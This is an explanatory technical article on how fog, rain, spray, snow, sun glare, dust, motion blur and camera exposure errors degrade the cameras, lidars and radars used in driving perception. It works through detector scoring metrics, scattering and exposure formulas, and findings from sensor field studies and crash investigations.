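# Severe Weather, Motion Blur and Camera Exposure as Safety Risks for Driving Perception

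## What is a natural distribution shift in driving perception?

Driving perception is the part of a car's software that turns raw sensor data into a description of the road, including where other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are, how fast they move, and where the lane runs. Most of it consists of models trained on labelled recordings, which work best on images that resemble those recordings. A natural distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data on the road that comes from the world or the sensor, rather than from an attack or a malfunction. Fog, rain, snow, low sun, darkness, motion blur and poor exposure all cause such shifts.

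Suppose a pedestrian crosses a street at four in the afternoon. The camera of an approaching car records a dark figure against pale asphalt, and the detector (the model that finds road users in the image) draws a box around it. An hour later the same person crosses back at the same spot, in front of the same car running the same software, but the sun is now just above the road behind them. Half the frame is white, the figure has no visible outline, and the detector does not find the pedestrian.

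That pedestrian is invented, but the circumstances are realistic. In 2023 Johna Story, aged 71, stepped out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y struck and killed her while its driver was using the company's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The article does not establish that glare made the cameras miss her, so the case illustrates dangerous conditions but does not explain how the failure happened.

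### From the sensor to the brake

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, the sensors capture a frame and the detector draws boxes around the road users in it. A tracker then links the boxes across frames to estimate each object's speed and heading. The planner predicts where the tracked objects will go and chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes to follow them.

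In a modular system of this kind, the planner's input is the list of objects, not the image, so it cannot account for a pedestrian who is missing from the list. The tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames, but only for a pedestrian the detector has already found.

What the detector hands over is simple. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write it as a set of triples

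f(x) = {(b, c, s)}

where x is the image, b a box, c a class such as "pedestrian" and s a confidence score. The software discards every triple whose score falls below a threshold. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object for which nothing survives.

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces each object missed by two common detector designs to the component that caused the miss. Sometimes the detector proposes no region that covers the object, or proposes a good region and then shifts the box off target. The classifier may mistake the object for a different class or for background. Occasionally the detector finds the object correctly but then discards the box, because a worse-placed box nearby has a higher score and the step that removes duplicates keeps the higher-scoring box.

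Some of these failures are more dangerous than others. A detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist still reports an obstacle, so the car will probably brake, but one that mistakes the pedestrian for background reports no obstacle at all. A missing proposal is particularly hard to fix because, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, improving the classifier cannot recover an object that the earlier stage never passed to it.

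### Two distributions

Xu (2025) explains in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that training and testing a detector assumes the training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let p(x, y) be the distribution of images x and correct answers y in the developer's recordings, and q(x, y) the distribution on the road. A developer who tests on held-out recordings measures the average error under p, but the passenger cares about the average error under q. If p and q differ, the measured error no longer estimates the error on the road.

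A change in weather can leave a detector's accuracy almost unchanged or cut it by more than half. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues trained a detector on clear daytime scenes from a driving simulator. On a 100-point accuracy scale, it scored 46.9 in those conditions, 47.4 under partly cloudy skies and 21.0 in fog.

Researchers usually file bad weather under covariate shift, which means

p(x) ≠ q(x), while p(y|x) = q(y|x).

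In a covariate shift, the images change, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also treats changes in light and weather as covariate shift.

This does harm even though the right answers have not changed, because the model has learned them only for the kinds of images it was trained on. Training weights an error by how often p produces that kind of image, so where p(x) is close to zero, training barely constrains the model's output. For example, the public LISA dataset of traffic signs contains no sun glare, and according to *GLARE* (2022), a later dataset of signs in glare, the accuracy of mainstream detectors trained on LISA drops drastically on images with sun glare.

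Textbooks describe two other kinds of shift. In a label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but each class looks the same as before, as when fewer pedestrians are out on a weekday morning than in the recordings. In a concept shift, the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), changes, for example when a developer decides that a person on an electric scooter no longer counts as a pedestrian. A real storm causes more than one kind of shift at once, because it changes how people look and also sends many of them indoors.

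The covariate-shift formula is a decent approximation for drizzle and a poor one for dense fog. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y. On the road the causation runs the other way. The scene causes the image, with the weather and the camera in between, so the weather acts on p(x|y), and Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

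Suppose the fog is so thick that the camera returns the same grey frame whether or not someone is standing ahead. Then p(x|y) is the same for both values of y, so it cancels against p(x) in Bayes' rule, leaving p(y|x) = p(y). Even the best possible detector can only report the base rate. If a pedestrian stands at that spot one time in fifty, its output is 2 percent for every grey frame. Base rates differ between a motorway and a school street, so the correct output for an identical grey frame differs too, and the equality p(y|x) = q(y|x) fails.

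Bad weather can make an image unfamiliar to the perception model, or it can remove information the model needs. More foggy training data helps with unfamiliar images, but when the weather completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, only a different sensor or a lower speed will help.

### Natural shifts and their neighbours

An adversarial attack also changes the input, but an attacker chooses the change because it fools the model, for example a particular pattern of stickers on a stop sign. Nobody chooses fog for that reason, so with weather, engineers are concerned with how often it occurs and how severe it gets rather than with what an attacker might find.

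Objects absent from the training data are a separate problem. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) illustrates both, with one picture of a road in glare and another of an unknown object in the car's field of view. The paper's glare scenario is close to the invented one above, with a pedestrian crossing from left to right under a low winter sun. The detector was trained to recognize pedestrians, but the glare hides the visual evidence it needs to detect this one.

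Hardware faults are the hardest to separate from natural distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues list system faults among the causes of covariate shift, including cameras that produce blurred images and mountings that degrade and vibrate. This makes sense statistically, since a blurred frame looks much the same whether a loose bracket or a pothole shook the camera. The distinction still matters for safety work because a fault can be repaired and a self-test may find it, while a healthy camera pointed into the sun can pass every self-test. Harm from a system that works as built falls under a separate discipline, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

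Natural shifts are either environmental or sensor-level. Environmental shifts (fog, rain, snow, glare, night) change the light before it reaches the lens. Sensor-level shifts (motion blur, wrong exposure, electronic noise, dirt or water on the glass) arise at the lens or behind it. Much research studies one condition at a time, but several tend to occur together on the road. At night a camera must collect light for longer, which blurs whatever moves, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. *Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani and Wang, 2021) notes that the look of glare depends on the camera's shutter speed and exposure level, so the same sun looks different to cameras with different settings. Water makes glare worse, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a collection of glare images that includes wet roads on which the reflected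 sun wipes out the road markings.

Conditions also change during a drive. Most driving datasets consist of short clips with roughly constant weather, so Sun and colleagues added 600 simulated sequences in which a clear day gradually turns foggy, rainy, overcast or dark and then clears again. A car that leaves a tunnel into low sun undergoes a similar change in about a second.

### Scoring a detector

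To say how much a shift costs, researchers first need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap between predicted and true box / total area that the two boxes cover.

A pedestrian occupies a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes overlap on 30 × 100 pixels and together cover 50 × 100, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.33. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5, so they would count this prediction as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed, even though a car that acted on it might well brake in time.

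With true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) counted in this way, Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, define

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. In an invented test with ten pedestrians, a detector returns ten boxes. The table lists the boxes by confidence, and each row gives the precision and recall from keeping that box and all the boxes above it.

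| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.91 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 0.82 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.74 | no | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 0.66 | yes | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | yes | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 0.41 | no | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| 0.22 | yes | 0.80 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the car keeps seven boxes. Six are correct, so precision is 0.86 and recall is 0.6, and four of the ten pedestrians are missed. Two of those four had boxes with confidence below 0.5, and the other two had no box at any threshold.

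Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table as the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual calculation assigns each step in recall the highest precision achieved at that recall or above. Here, four steps have a precision of 1.00, two have 0.86, two have 0.80 and two have zero, so the AP is 0.73. Most research papers report mAP, the mean AP over all classes, but they don't all compute it the same way. In an example from Padilla and colleagues with 15 objects and 24 detections, two accepted methods give APs of 26.84 percent and 24.56 percent for the same boxes.

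A more serious problem for safety is that AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose low sun halves every score in the table. The order stays the same, so AP is still 0.73. But the highest score is now 0.475, below the threshold of 0.5, so the car misses all ten pedestrians. Real glare would not affect the scores so uniformly, and real AP does fall in bad weather. Still, a car uses the threshold its developers set, and because AP averages over all thresholds, it can stay high even when detection fails at that one.

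### Where the system should work, and who is driving

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the system is supposed to work. A driverless taxi service might exclude snow, for instance. Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD and the training data as two regions that only partly overlap. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, Chinese signs are outside the ODD. The detector may also not have learned to recognize a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though that sign is inside the ODD.

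A developer can rule out driving in heavy snow and check the forecast, but low sun is usually harder to avoid, because a car that operates in daylight will eventually encounter it, whatever its training data contained. A developer can also rule out driving in fog, but a fog bank can drift across the road in the middle of a trip, so the rule protects people only if the car detects the fog.

The consequences of a missed pedestrian depend on who is responsible for watching the road. Driver assistance requires a human to supervise throughout and take over when the system errs, while an automated driving system does the driving and must bring the car to safety by itself. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance, despite its name. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in 2024, it recorded that Tesla itself labels the system partial driving automation.

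In principle, then, the driver makes up for whatever the detector misses. Natural shifts make this harder than most failures do, because sun glare and fog impair the driver's view as well as the camera's. An early warning would help, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed for *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver to them, until immediately before impact.

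## How do fog, rain, snow and glare change what the sensors record?

Driverless cars usually carry cameras, lidar and radar, while some driver-assistance systems rely on cameras alone. A camera collects light that the sun, the sky or headlights cast on the scene. A lidar fires short infrared laser pulses, times the echoes and turns each echo into a point at a measured distance. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and approach speed.

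Weather can interfere with sensing in the air, on the window in front of the sensor, or on the object itself. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* makes this distinction for lidar. Most of the theory covers interference in the air, but in outdoor measurements much of the interference comes from wet windows and wet targets.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter light. They remove part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they redirect daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the scene. Koschmieder's model, the standard description of both effects, is

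I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object, and β is larger for thicker fog.

Take two surfaces at the same distance, such as a coat and the asphalt beside it. Subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the fog's own light and leaves

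I₁ − I₂ = t·(J₁ − J₂),

so t is also the share of contrast that survives. Visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 5 percent. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, give it as 2.996/β, or about 3/β. By definition, fog means a visibility below 1 km.

When visibility is 100 m, the fog's extinction coefficient β is 0.03 per metre. At a distance of 50 m, exp(−1.5), or 22 percent, of the contrast survives, and at 100 m only 5 percent does. If the coat has a brightness of 40 on a camera's scale from 0 to 255, the asphalt 90 and the fog 200, the coat and asphalt differ by 50 levels in clear air. In this fog, the camera records them as about 164 and 176 at 50 m, and 192 and 194.5 at 100 m. Software can amplify the remaining difference, but this also amplifies the camera's electronic noise.

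Because contrast falls exponentially with distance, nearby objects lose much less of it. A pedestrian 20 m away keeps 55 percent of the contrast, so the near part of an image can look quite usable while the far part, where a fast car most needs information, is no longer visible.

The model assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is the same everywhere, which Sakaridis and colleagues consider generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. Real fog also comes in patches, and *Fog-FWL* (2026) simulates patches that sit directly in front of objects. If a patch sits in front of a pedestrian, the average visibility for the whole road can badly overstate how much light from that pedestrian reaches the sensor.

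### Lidar and radar in fog

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) model this by multiplying the echo from a solid object at range R by exp(−2αR), where α has the same role as β. With α at 0.03 per metre, 5 percent of the echo survives from an object at 50 m and 0.25 percent from an object at 100 m. This loss is in addition to the normal weakening with distance.

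Fog droplets also reflect part of each lidar pulse straight back to the sensor. Hahner and colleagues model the received signal as a sharp echo from the solid object plus a broad one from the fog. The fog's echo peaks close to the car because the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not fully overlap within the first metre or two, and both distance and fog weaken the signal further out. In one of their examples, the fog's peak is higher than that of an object 30 m away, so a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo records a point in empty air and misses the object.

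Hahner and colleagues point out that in lidar recordings of real fog, the lidar recorded hardly any false points on the side of a road where a hill rose nearby, because the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's, but many on the other side, where there was open space behind the guardrail. Some lidars can output the last echo as well as the strongest, which reduced the false points in fog but still left a significant number.

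How much fog affects a lidar depends heavily on the product. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) compared three lidars side by side on a German airfield for six months. In fog, the Velodyne produced almost no false points. The Ouster began to produce them when visibility fell below 800 m, nearly all within half a metre of the sensor. The Blickfeld began to produce them when visibility fell below 2,500 m, mostly between 3 and 10 m from the sensor.

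All three lost echoes from test boards 50 to 66 m away in thinner fog than the formula predicts. Detection dropped rapidly at a visibility of around 2,000 m, where attenuation alone should remove only 14 to 18 percent of the echo. The reference instrument may account for part of the difference, because it pointed away from the boards and averaged over a minute, while the fog drifted and changed faster than that. For much thicker fog, *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites a study in which lidar recorded nothing beyond 20 m once visibility fell to 50 m.

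Fog has little effect on radar. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) explain in *FogDrive* that a 77 GHz automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Droplets so much smaller than the radar wavelength barely disturb the wave, but they strongly scatter infrared light, whose wavelength is close to their size.

Fog can still weaken a radar echo by wetting surfaces. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed outdoor targets for two years. During one foggy night, visibility was steadily low, but the radar signal kept falling. They attribute the decline to water collecting on the targets and the sensor's surface.

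### Rain: the air, the window and the road

Falling rain scatters light much as fog does, but its larger drops also leave visible streaks because they move during the exposure. Smith and colleagues measured the finest pattern the camera could record with half its contrast intact. In a storm that peaked at 112 mm per hour, that pattern became coarser as the rain grew heavier.

Later that day it rained again, at less than 7 mm per hour. The camera's readings held steady for about half an hour. Then drops formed on the window of its housing, and at times the image was less sharp than in the downpour. The comparison is imperfect because the heavy rain fell in the dim light around dawn. But the analysis left out every frame in which drops hid the target, so it probably understates the harm that drops do.

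Linnhoff and colleagues put a roof over their lidars to keep water off the covers, so their results are a fair measure of the effect of rain in the air. The number of echoes from the test boards began to drop at around 10 mm of rain per hour. The Velodyne stopped detecting all three boards at about 50 mm per hour, while the other two lidars stopped detecting only the furthest board, at about 70 mm per hour. The rain also produced false points. At 59 mm per hour, more than one in five of the Blickfeld's laser beams returned an echo from the air. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* points out that a drop very close to the emitter can return a peak like that of a real object on the road.

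Raindrops are large enough to affect radar too. Smith and colleagues found that the echo from a target 175 m away lost about 0.16 decibels for every additional millimetre of rain per hour. At 10 mm per hour, that removes about 30 percent of the signal's power. At the height of the storm, with some hail mixed in, the echo dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, and the target almost disappeared. Heavy rain also fills the radar's short range with clutter, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*.

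After the heavy rain stopped, all three kinds of sensor took time to recover, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. An operational design domain that permits driving below a certain rain rate would therefore let the car resume driving while its sensors were still impaired. Even with five instruments across the site, Smith and colleagues could measure the heaviest rain only to within about 20 mm per hour. They conclude that the vehicle will have to assess how well its own sensors are working.

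Traffic also throws up spray, which can be a problem on a wet road even when it isn't raining. Tyres pick up water in their tread and fling it backwards, and push a wave out to the side. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) states that most of the drops are between 0.2 and 6 mm across and that the amount of spray depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water.

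*SemanticSpray++* (2024) provides labels for recordings from a test car that followed a small car and a van across a wet airstrip, 20 to 30 m behind and at up to 130 km/h. In the images, spray blurs the vehicle ahead and the wipers sometimes cover it. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), camera-based detection produced small false boxes around the rear lights and sometimes missed the spraying vehicle completely, most noticeably at night. In the lidar data, the detector found ghost objects in the spray, and one lidar was so badly blocked that too few points remained to detect the real vehicle.

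A wet road also acts as a partial mirror. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* lists reflections from wet roads first among the ways weather affects its driverless cars. In some *SemanticSpray++* images, sunlight reflected off the wet surface overexposes part of the frame and hides the vehicle ahead.

### Snow in the air, on the road and on the sensor

Falling snowflakes produce false lidar points close to the car. In the recordings by Linnhoff and colleagues, 95 percent of the Velodyne's false points in snow lay between 0.5 and 11 m away. The test boards remained detectable in the snowfall they measured, but this may not hold in a blizzard. The number of false points for a given amount of snow differed more than twentyfold between days. Linnhoff and colleagues suspect that the flakes differed in size and wetness, or that snow on the sensor weakened the beam. If snow weakened the beam, fewer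 false points would mean that the sensor was detecting less, not that conditions were better.

Snow that a vehicle throws up behind it can be more misleading than evenly falling snow, because it moves with the traffic. *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports that the lidar points from such a trail formed clusters, which the software tracked as objects. Exhaust plumes also caused lidar returns, which surprised the researchers.

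Snow on the ground hides lane markings even from a camera that is working perfectly. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes road surfaces that range from a light dusting with tyre tracks to slush and ice, with snow piled up along the roadside. Better optics cannot recover the covered markings, so a car needs another way to work out where the lane runs, such as a map or the paths of other vehicles.

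Ice and packed snow can stay on the sensor after the snowfall ends. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) list ice and mud among the deposits that block a lidar's window, and note that material on a radar's cover also weakens its signal. Waymo says its cars use heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear.

### Glare

Where the sun's image falls on the camera's sensor, the pixels receive more light than they can measure, so they saturate and output their maximum value. Saturation alone would erase detail only in the patch around the sun, but the lens also spreads stray light over the rest of the picture.

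*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which concerns cameras in space, defines stray light as light that reflects inside the lens in unintended ways. The source, such as the sun, can lie slightly outside the field of view. Stray light can form distinct spots and rings or spread as a diffuse veil. The spots arise when light bounces between lens surfaces, and *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes that lenses with more elements produce more of them.

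The veil resembles fog, but it affects contrast differently. Fog shrinks the brightness difference between coat and asphalt, whereas stray light adds the same amount to both and preserves the difference until the camera reaches its maximum value. If the veil adds 200 levels to the coat at 40 and the asphalt at 90, the sums are 240 and 290. The scale stops at 255, so only 15 of the 50 levels of difference remain. If the veil adds 250, both surfaces are pure white and the pedestrian has no outline. Processing can subtract a veil from pixels that still differ, but it cannot restore a difference that the sensor never recorded.

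Lens coatings reduce stray light considerably, but *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that they do not eliminate it, because plastic and painted surfaces inside the camera also reflect light. Cameras with a high dynamic range (a wide span between the darkest and brightest light they can record in one frame) saturate only in brighter light, but many scenes exceed even their range, according to the same paper.

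Direct sun affects some lidars too. Linnhoff and colleagues found that the Velodyne and the Blickfeld produced false points in the direction of the rising sun, across their entire distance range. In one Blickfeld recording, 90 percent of these points lay within 3 degrees of the sun's centre horizontally and vertically. Sunlight reflecting off a parked car had a similar effect, but the Ouster showed neither problem.

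### Dust

Airborne dust appears repeatedly in crash records, and it affects light much as fog does. *RB-Dust* (2023), a set of images of dust raised by farm machinery, applies the scattering model used for fog. Unlike fog, dust often forms a dense cloud with a sharp edge, behind a vehicle on a dry track or at the front of a desert storm.

Researchers made airborne clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate for *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021). A cloud 6 m from the lidar appeared as a cluster of points, and the car and truck behind the cloud returned fewer and weaker echoes.

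On construction sites, choosing the last echo instead of the strongest helps preserve the surfaces behind dust, according to *Autoware in Construction* (2026). The paper's method also removes dust by discarding weak echoes that do not come from the ground. In its example, the traffic cones and a mannequin behind the cloud returned echoes strong enough to pass the filter. But dust weakens real echoes as well as adding false ones, so the filter might remove a person in dark clothing behind thicker dust.

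### What radar keeps and what it lacks

Radar still measures an object's distance and approach speed in fog, dust and darkness. In *All Weather Perception*, water and snow spray did not affect the radar at all. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) recommends using radar to fill the gaps that fog and smoke leave in camera and lidar data.

Radar data is sparse. Panwar and colleagues set the radar on their simulated car to 18,000 points per second, compared with 1.3 million for the lidar. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as more robust in bad weather but limited to coarse geometry. An error of one degree in direction shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by 1.7 m, enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

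Speed measurements are also less helpful for some objects than for others. Radar measures motion towards or away from the car, so it picks up almost none of the walking speed of a pedestrian who crosses at a right angle. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as the signs, bridges and metal covers around it. If the software reacted to every stationary echo, the car would brake constantly, but if it discounted those echoes, it might ignore the stopped car. Possenti and colleagues describe another problem, in which radio waves bounce off reflective surroundings and produce ghost targets where there is no object.

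The table lists the evidence by condition and sensor. Several cells contain an observation instead of a number, and the cells for radar in low sun and in dust are based on a review of earlier work.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Smith and colleagues: fine detail improved slightly as fog cleared, before overexposure upset the readings | Linnhoff and colleagues: echoes from boards at 50–66 m dropped rapidly at a visibility of about 2,000 m | Smith and colleagues: signal kept falling at steady visibility, probably because surfaces were wet |
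| Rain | Smith and colleagues: drops on the window in rain below 7 mm/h at times blurred the image more than the earlier downpour | Linnhoff and colleagues: one of three lidars lost every board at about 50 mm/h | Smith and colleagues: echo from 175 m fell by 20 decibels in rain above 100 mm/h with some hail |
| Spray | *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*: some vehicles missed completely, most noticeably at night | *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*: ghost objects in the spray | *All Weather Perception*: no effect |
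| Snow | *All Weather Perception*: snow spray had an effect only when dense enough to cloud the lens and hide the vehicle | Linnhoff and colleagues: 95 percent of one lidar's false points within 11 m, boards still detected | *All Weather Perception*: no effect from snow spray |
| Low sun | *SemanticSpray++*: direct or reflected sun hid a vehicle 20–30 m ahead | Linnhoff and colleagues: false points towards the sun in two of three lidars | Possenti and colleagues: largely immune to lighting conditions |
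| Dust | *RB-Dust*: detection of people improved after software removed the dust | *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*: a cloud at 6 m added false points and weakened the echoes behind it | Possenti and colleagues: deposits on the cover weaken the signal |

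## How do motion blur and wrong exposure spoil a camera image?

Fog and glare alter the light before it reaches the sensor. But even in clear air, a pedestrian can be impossible to make out in a camera image if the camera collects light for too long or too briefly, or if the view moves during the exposure. These errors also occur in bad weather, because storm clouds reduce the available light.

### How a camera exposes a frame

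Light frees electrons in each pixel of the sensor, and the pixel stores them during the exposure time. The electronics then multiply the signal by a gain and turn it into a number. On a scale from 0 to 255,

pixel value = min(255, g × (φt + n)),

where φ is the rate at which light frees electrons, t the exposure time, n the noise and g the gain.

A longer exposure and a higher gain both brighten the picture, but only the longer exposure collects more light. Gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. A wider aperture would also collect more light, but most car cameras have a fixed one.

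Some of the noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, its count varies by about √N from frame to frame. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) also models dark current, the electrons that the sensor releases without any light. Reading out the pixel adds a little more noise.

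Suppose that on an unlit street, light from a dark coat frees 2 electrons per millisecond in each pixel, and light from the asphalt behind it frees 3. After a 5 ms exposure, the pixels hold about 10 and 15 electrons. The difference of 5 is no larger than its random variation, which is √(10 + 15) = 5. After 20 ms, the difference is 20 and the variation is 10, so the coat begins to stand out.

At the bright end, any pixel that would exceed 255 saturates, or clips, as it does in glare.

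### How far the image smears

A point at a distance Z from the camera and X to the side appears x = fX/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the point moves sideways at speed v, its image moves at fv/Z pixels per second. During the exposure it therefore draws a streak of length

b = fvt/Z.

*Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a more general formula, which reduces to this one when the motion is parallel to the image plane.

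If a camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels and an exposure time of 20 ms, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 15 m ahead, smears by 1,200 × 1.5 × 0.02 / 15 = 2.4 pixels. At that distance, an adult 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide is 136 pixels high and 40 wide in the image, so the smear does little harm.

When the car turns, the whole view sweeps across the sensor. Near the image centre, the streak has a length of

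b = fωt,

where ω is the turning rate in radians per second. At 30 degrees per second, or 0.524 radians per second, this gives about 12.6 pixels. Distance does not appear in the formula, so a pedestrian far away smears by as many pixels as one nearby. At 60 m, the same adult is only 34 pixels high and 10 wide, which is narrower than the streak.

When a car drives straight ahead, its camera image blurs more at the edges than at the centre. A pedestrian on a collision course with the car stays at almost the same place in the image while growing larger, so neither the car's movement nor their own blurs them much. The blur most likely to hide them occurs when the car rotates, as it does when turning at a junction or pitching on a rough road.

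### Noise or blur at night

The table applies these formulas to the coat on the unlit street. The second column shows the difference between coat and asphalt divided by its random variation, leaving out dark current and readout noise.

| Exposure time | Difference relative to noise | Smear of pedestrian at 15 m | Smear when turning at 30°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 ms | 0.5 | 0.15 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
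| 5 ms | 1 | 0.6 pixels | 3.1 pixels |
| 20 ms | 2 | 2.4 pixels | 12.6 pixels |

Cutting the exposure time to one sixteenth reduces the smear by a factor of 16 but the signal-to-noise ratio by only a factor of 4. This is often worthwhile for a nearby pedestrian, because a detector can combine evidence from thousands of noisy pixels. It is less likely to be worthwhile for a distant pedestrian, who covers only a few hundred pixels, and at very short exposures the readout noise can overwhelm the weak signal.

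*A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) uses this trade-off to make matching pairs of sharp and blurred pictures. Two identical cameras photographed passing vehicles, one with an extremely short exposure for the sharp picture and the other with a longer exposure for the blurred one. Their sensitivities were set so that both pictures were equally bright. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* studies the same trade-off with a simulator that models noise, ambient light and motion blur, and examines how it affects the detection of stop signs.

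### Why automatic exposure lags

Automatic exposure is a feedback loop. The camera measures the brightness of a frame it has already taken, compares it with a target and adjusts the exposure time and gain for a later frame. When the light changes suddenly, the camera still takes the next few frames with the old settings.

In *TDA4AL-Q1*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, an engineer describes a camera whose sensor needed two frames to apply a new gain. The software raised the gain setting by 56 percent in two steps while the measured brightness stayed the same. A controller that keeps correcting during such a delay overshoots and then corrects in the other direction, so the picture alternates between too bright and too dark. Engineers can damp the controller to prevent this, but it then responds more slowly to real changes in brightness.

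A tunnel exit is an especially bad place for this delay. In the dim tunnel, the controller sets a long exposure and a high gain. The exit first appears as a small bright patch that barely affects the average brightness, so it clips to white, along with any stopped car on the road outside. As the camera leaves the tunnel, most of the frame clips. The controller can detect that the picture is too bright but can't measure by how much, because a surface twice too bright and one 200 times too bright both read 255.

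If daylight is 256 times brighter than the tunnel, the controller has to halve the exposure eight times. At two frames per step and 30 frames per second, this takes just over half a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 13 m. These figures are invented, and a good controller may take larger steps. *Fast Vision-Based Road Tunnel Detection* describes software that recognises tunnel entrances and exits so that the system can signal the camera controller before the brightness changes.

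The controller also has to select which part of the picture to expose for. *Auto Algorithm Control*, a manual from the camera maker FLIR, warns that ordinary automatic exposure overexposes a brightly lit object in front of a dark background. Headlights create this situation when they light up a pedestrian in a pale coat on an unlit road.

*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) tested an exposure controller that gives more weight to the centre of the image. In simulated scenes, car detection was on average about as good as with several exposures of each scene. But the brightness range in those scenes was typically about 500 to 1, which uses most of a pixel's range without exceeding it, so the result is a poor guide to car detection at tunnel exits.

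### Scenes with too much contrast

Even a controller with no delay cannot expose every scene correctly. According to *Smart Cameras* (2020), the dynamic range of natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1, or 100 decibels (20 decibels for each factor of ten). Onzon and colleagues give a figure as high as 280 decibels for real-world scenes, which no current sensor can capture directly. A camera that covers 4,000 to 1 in one frame must lose the brightest part of a 100,000-to-1 scene, the darkest part, or some of each.

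*A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019) shows how wrong exposure hides parts of a scene, using a backlit cardboard sun with a smiling face. With a 30 ms exposure, the face is visible but the background is dark. At 240 ms, the lettering in the background appears, but the face has vanished and the gaps between the sun and its rays have shrunk. On a road, overexposure could erase the gap between two people or between a cyclist and a van.

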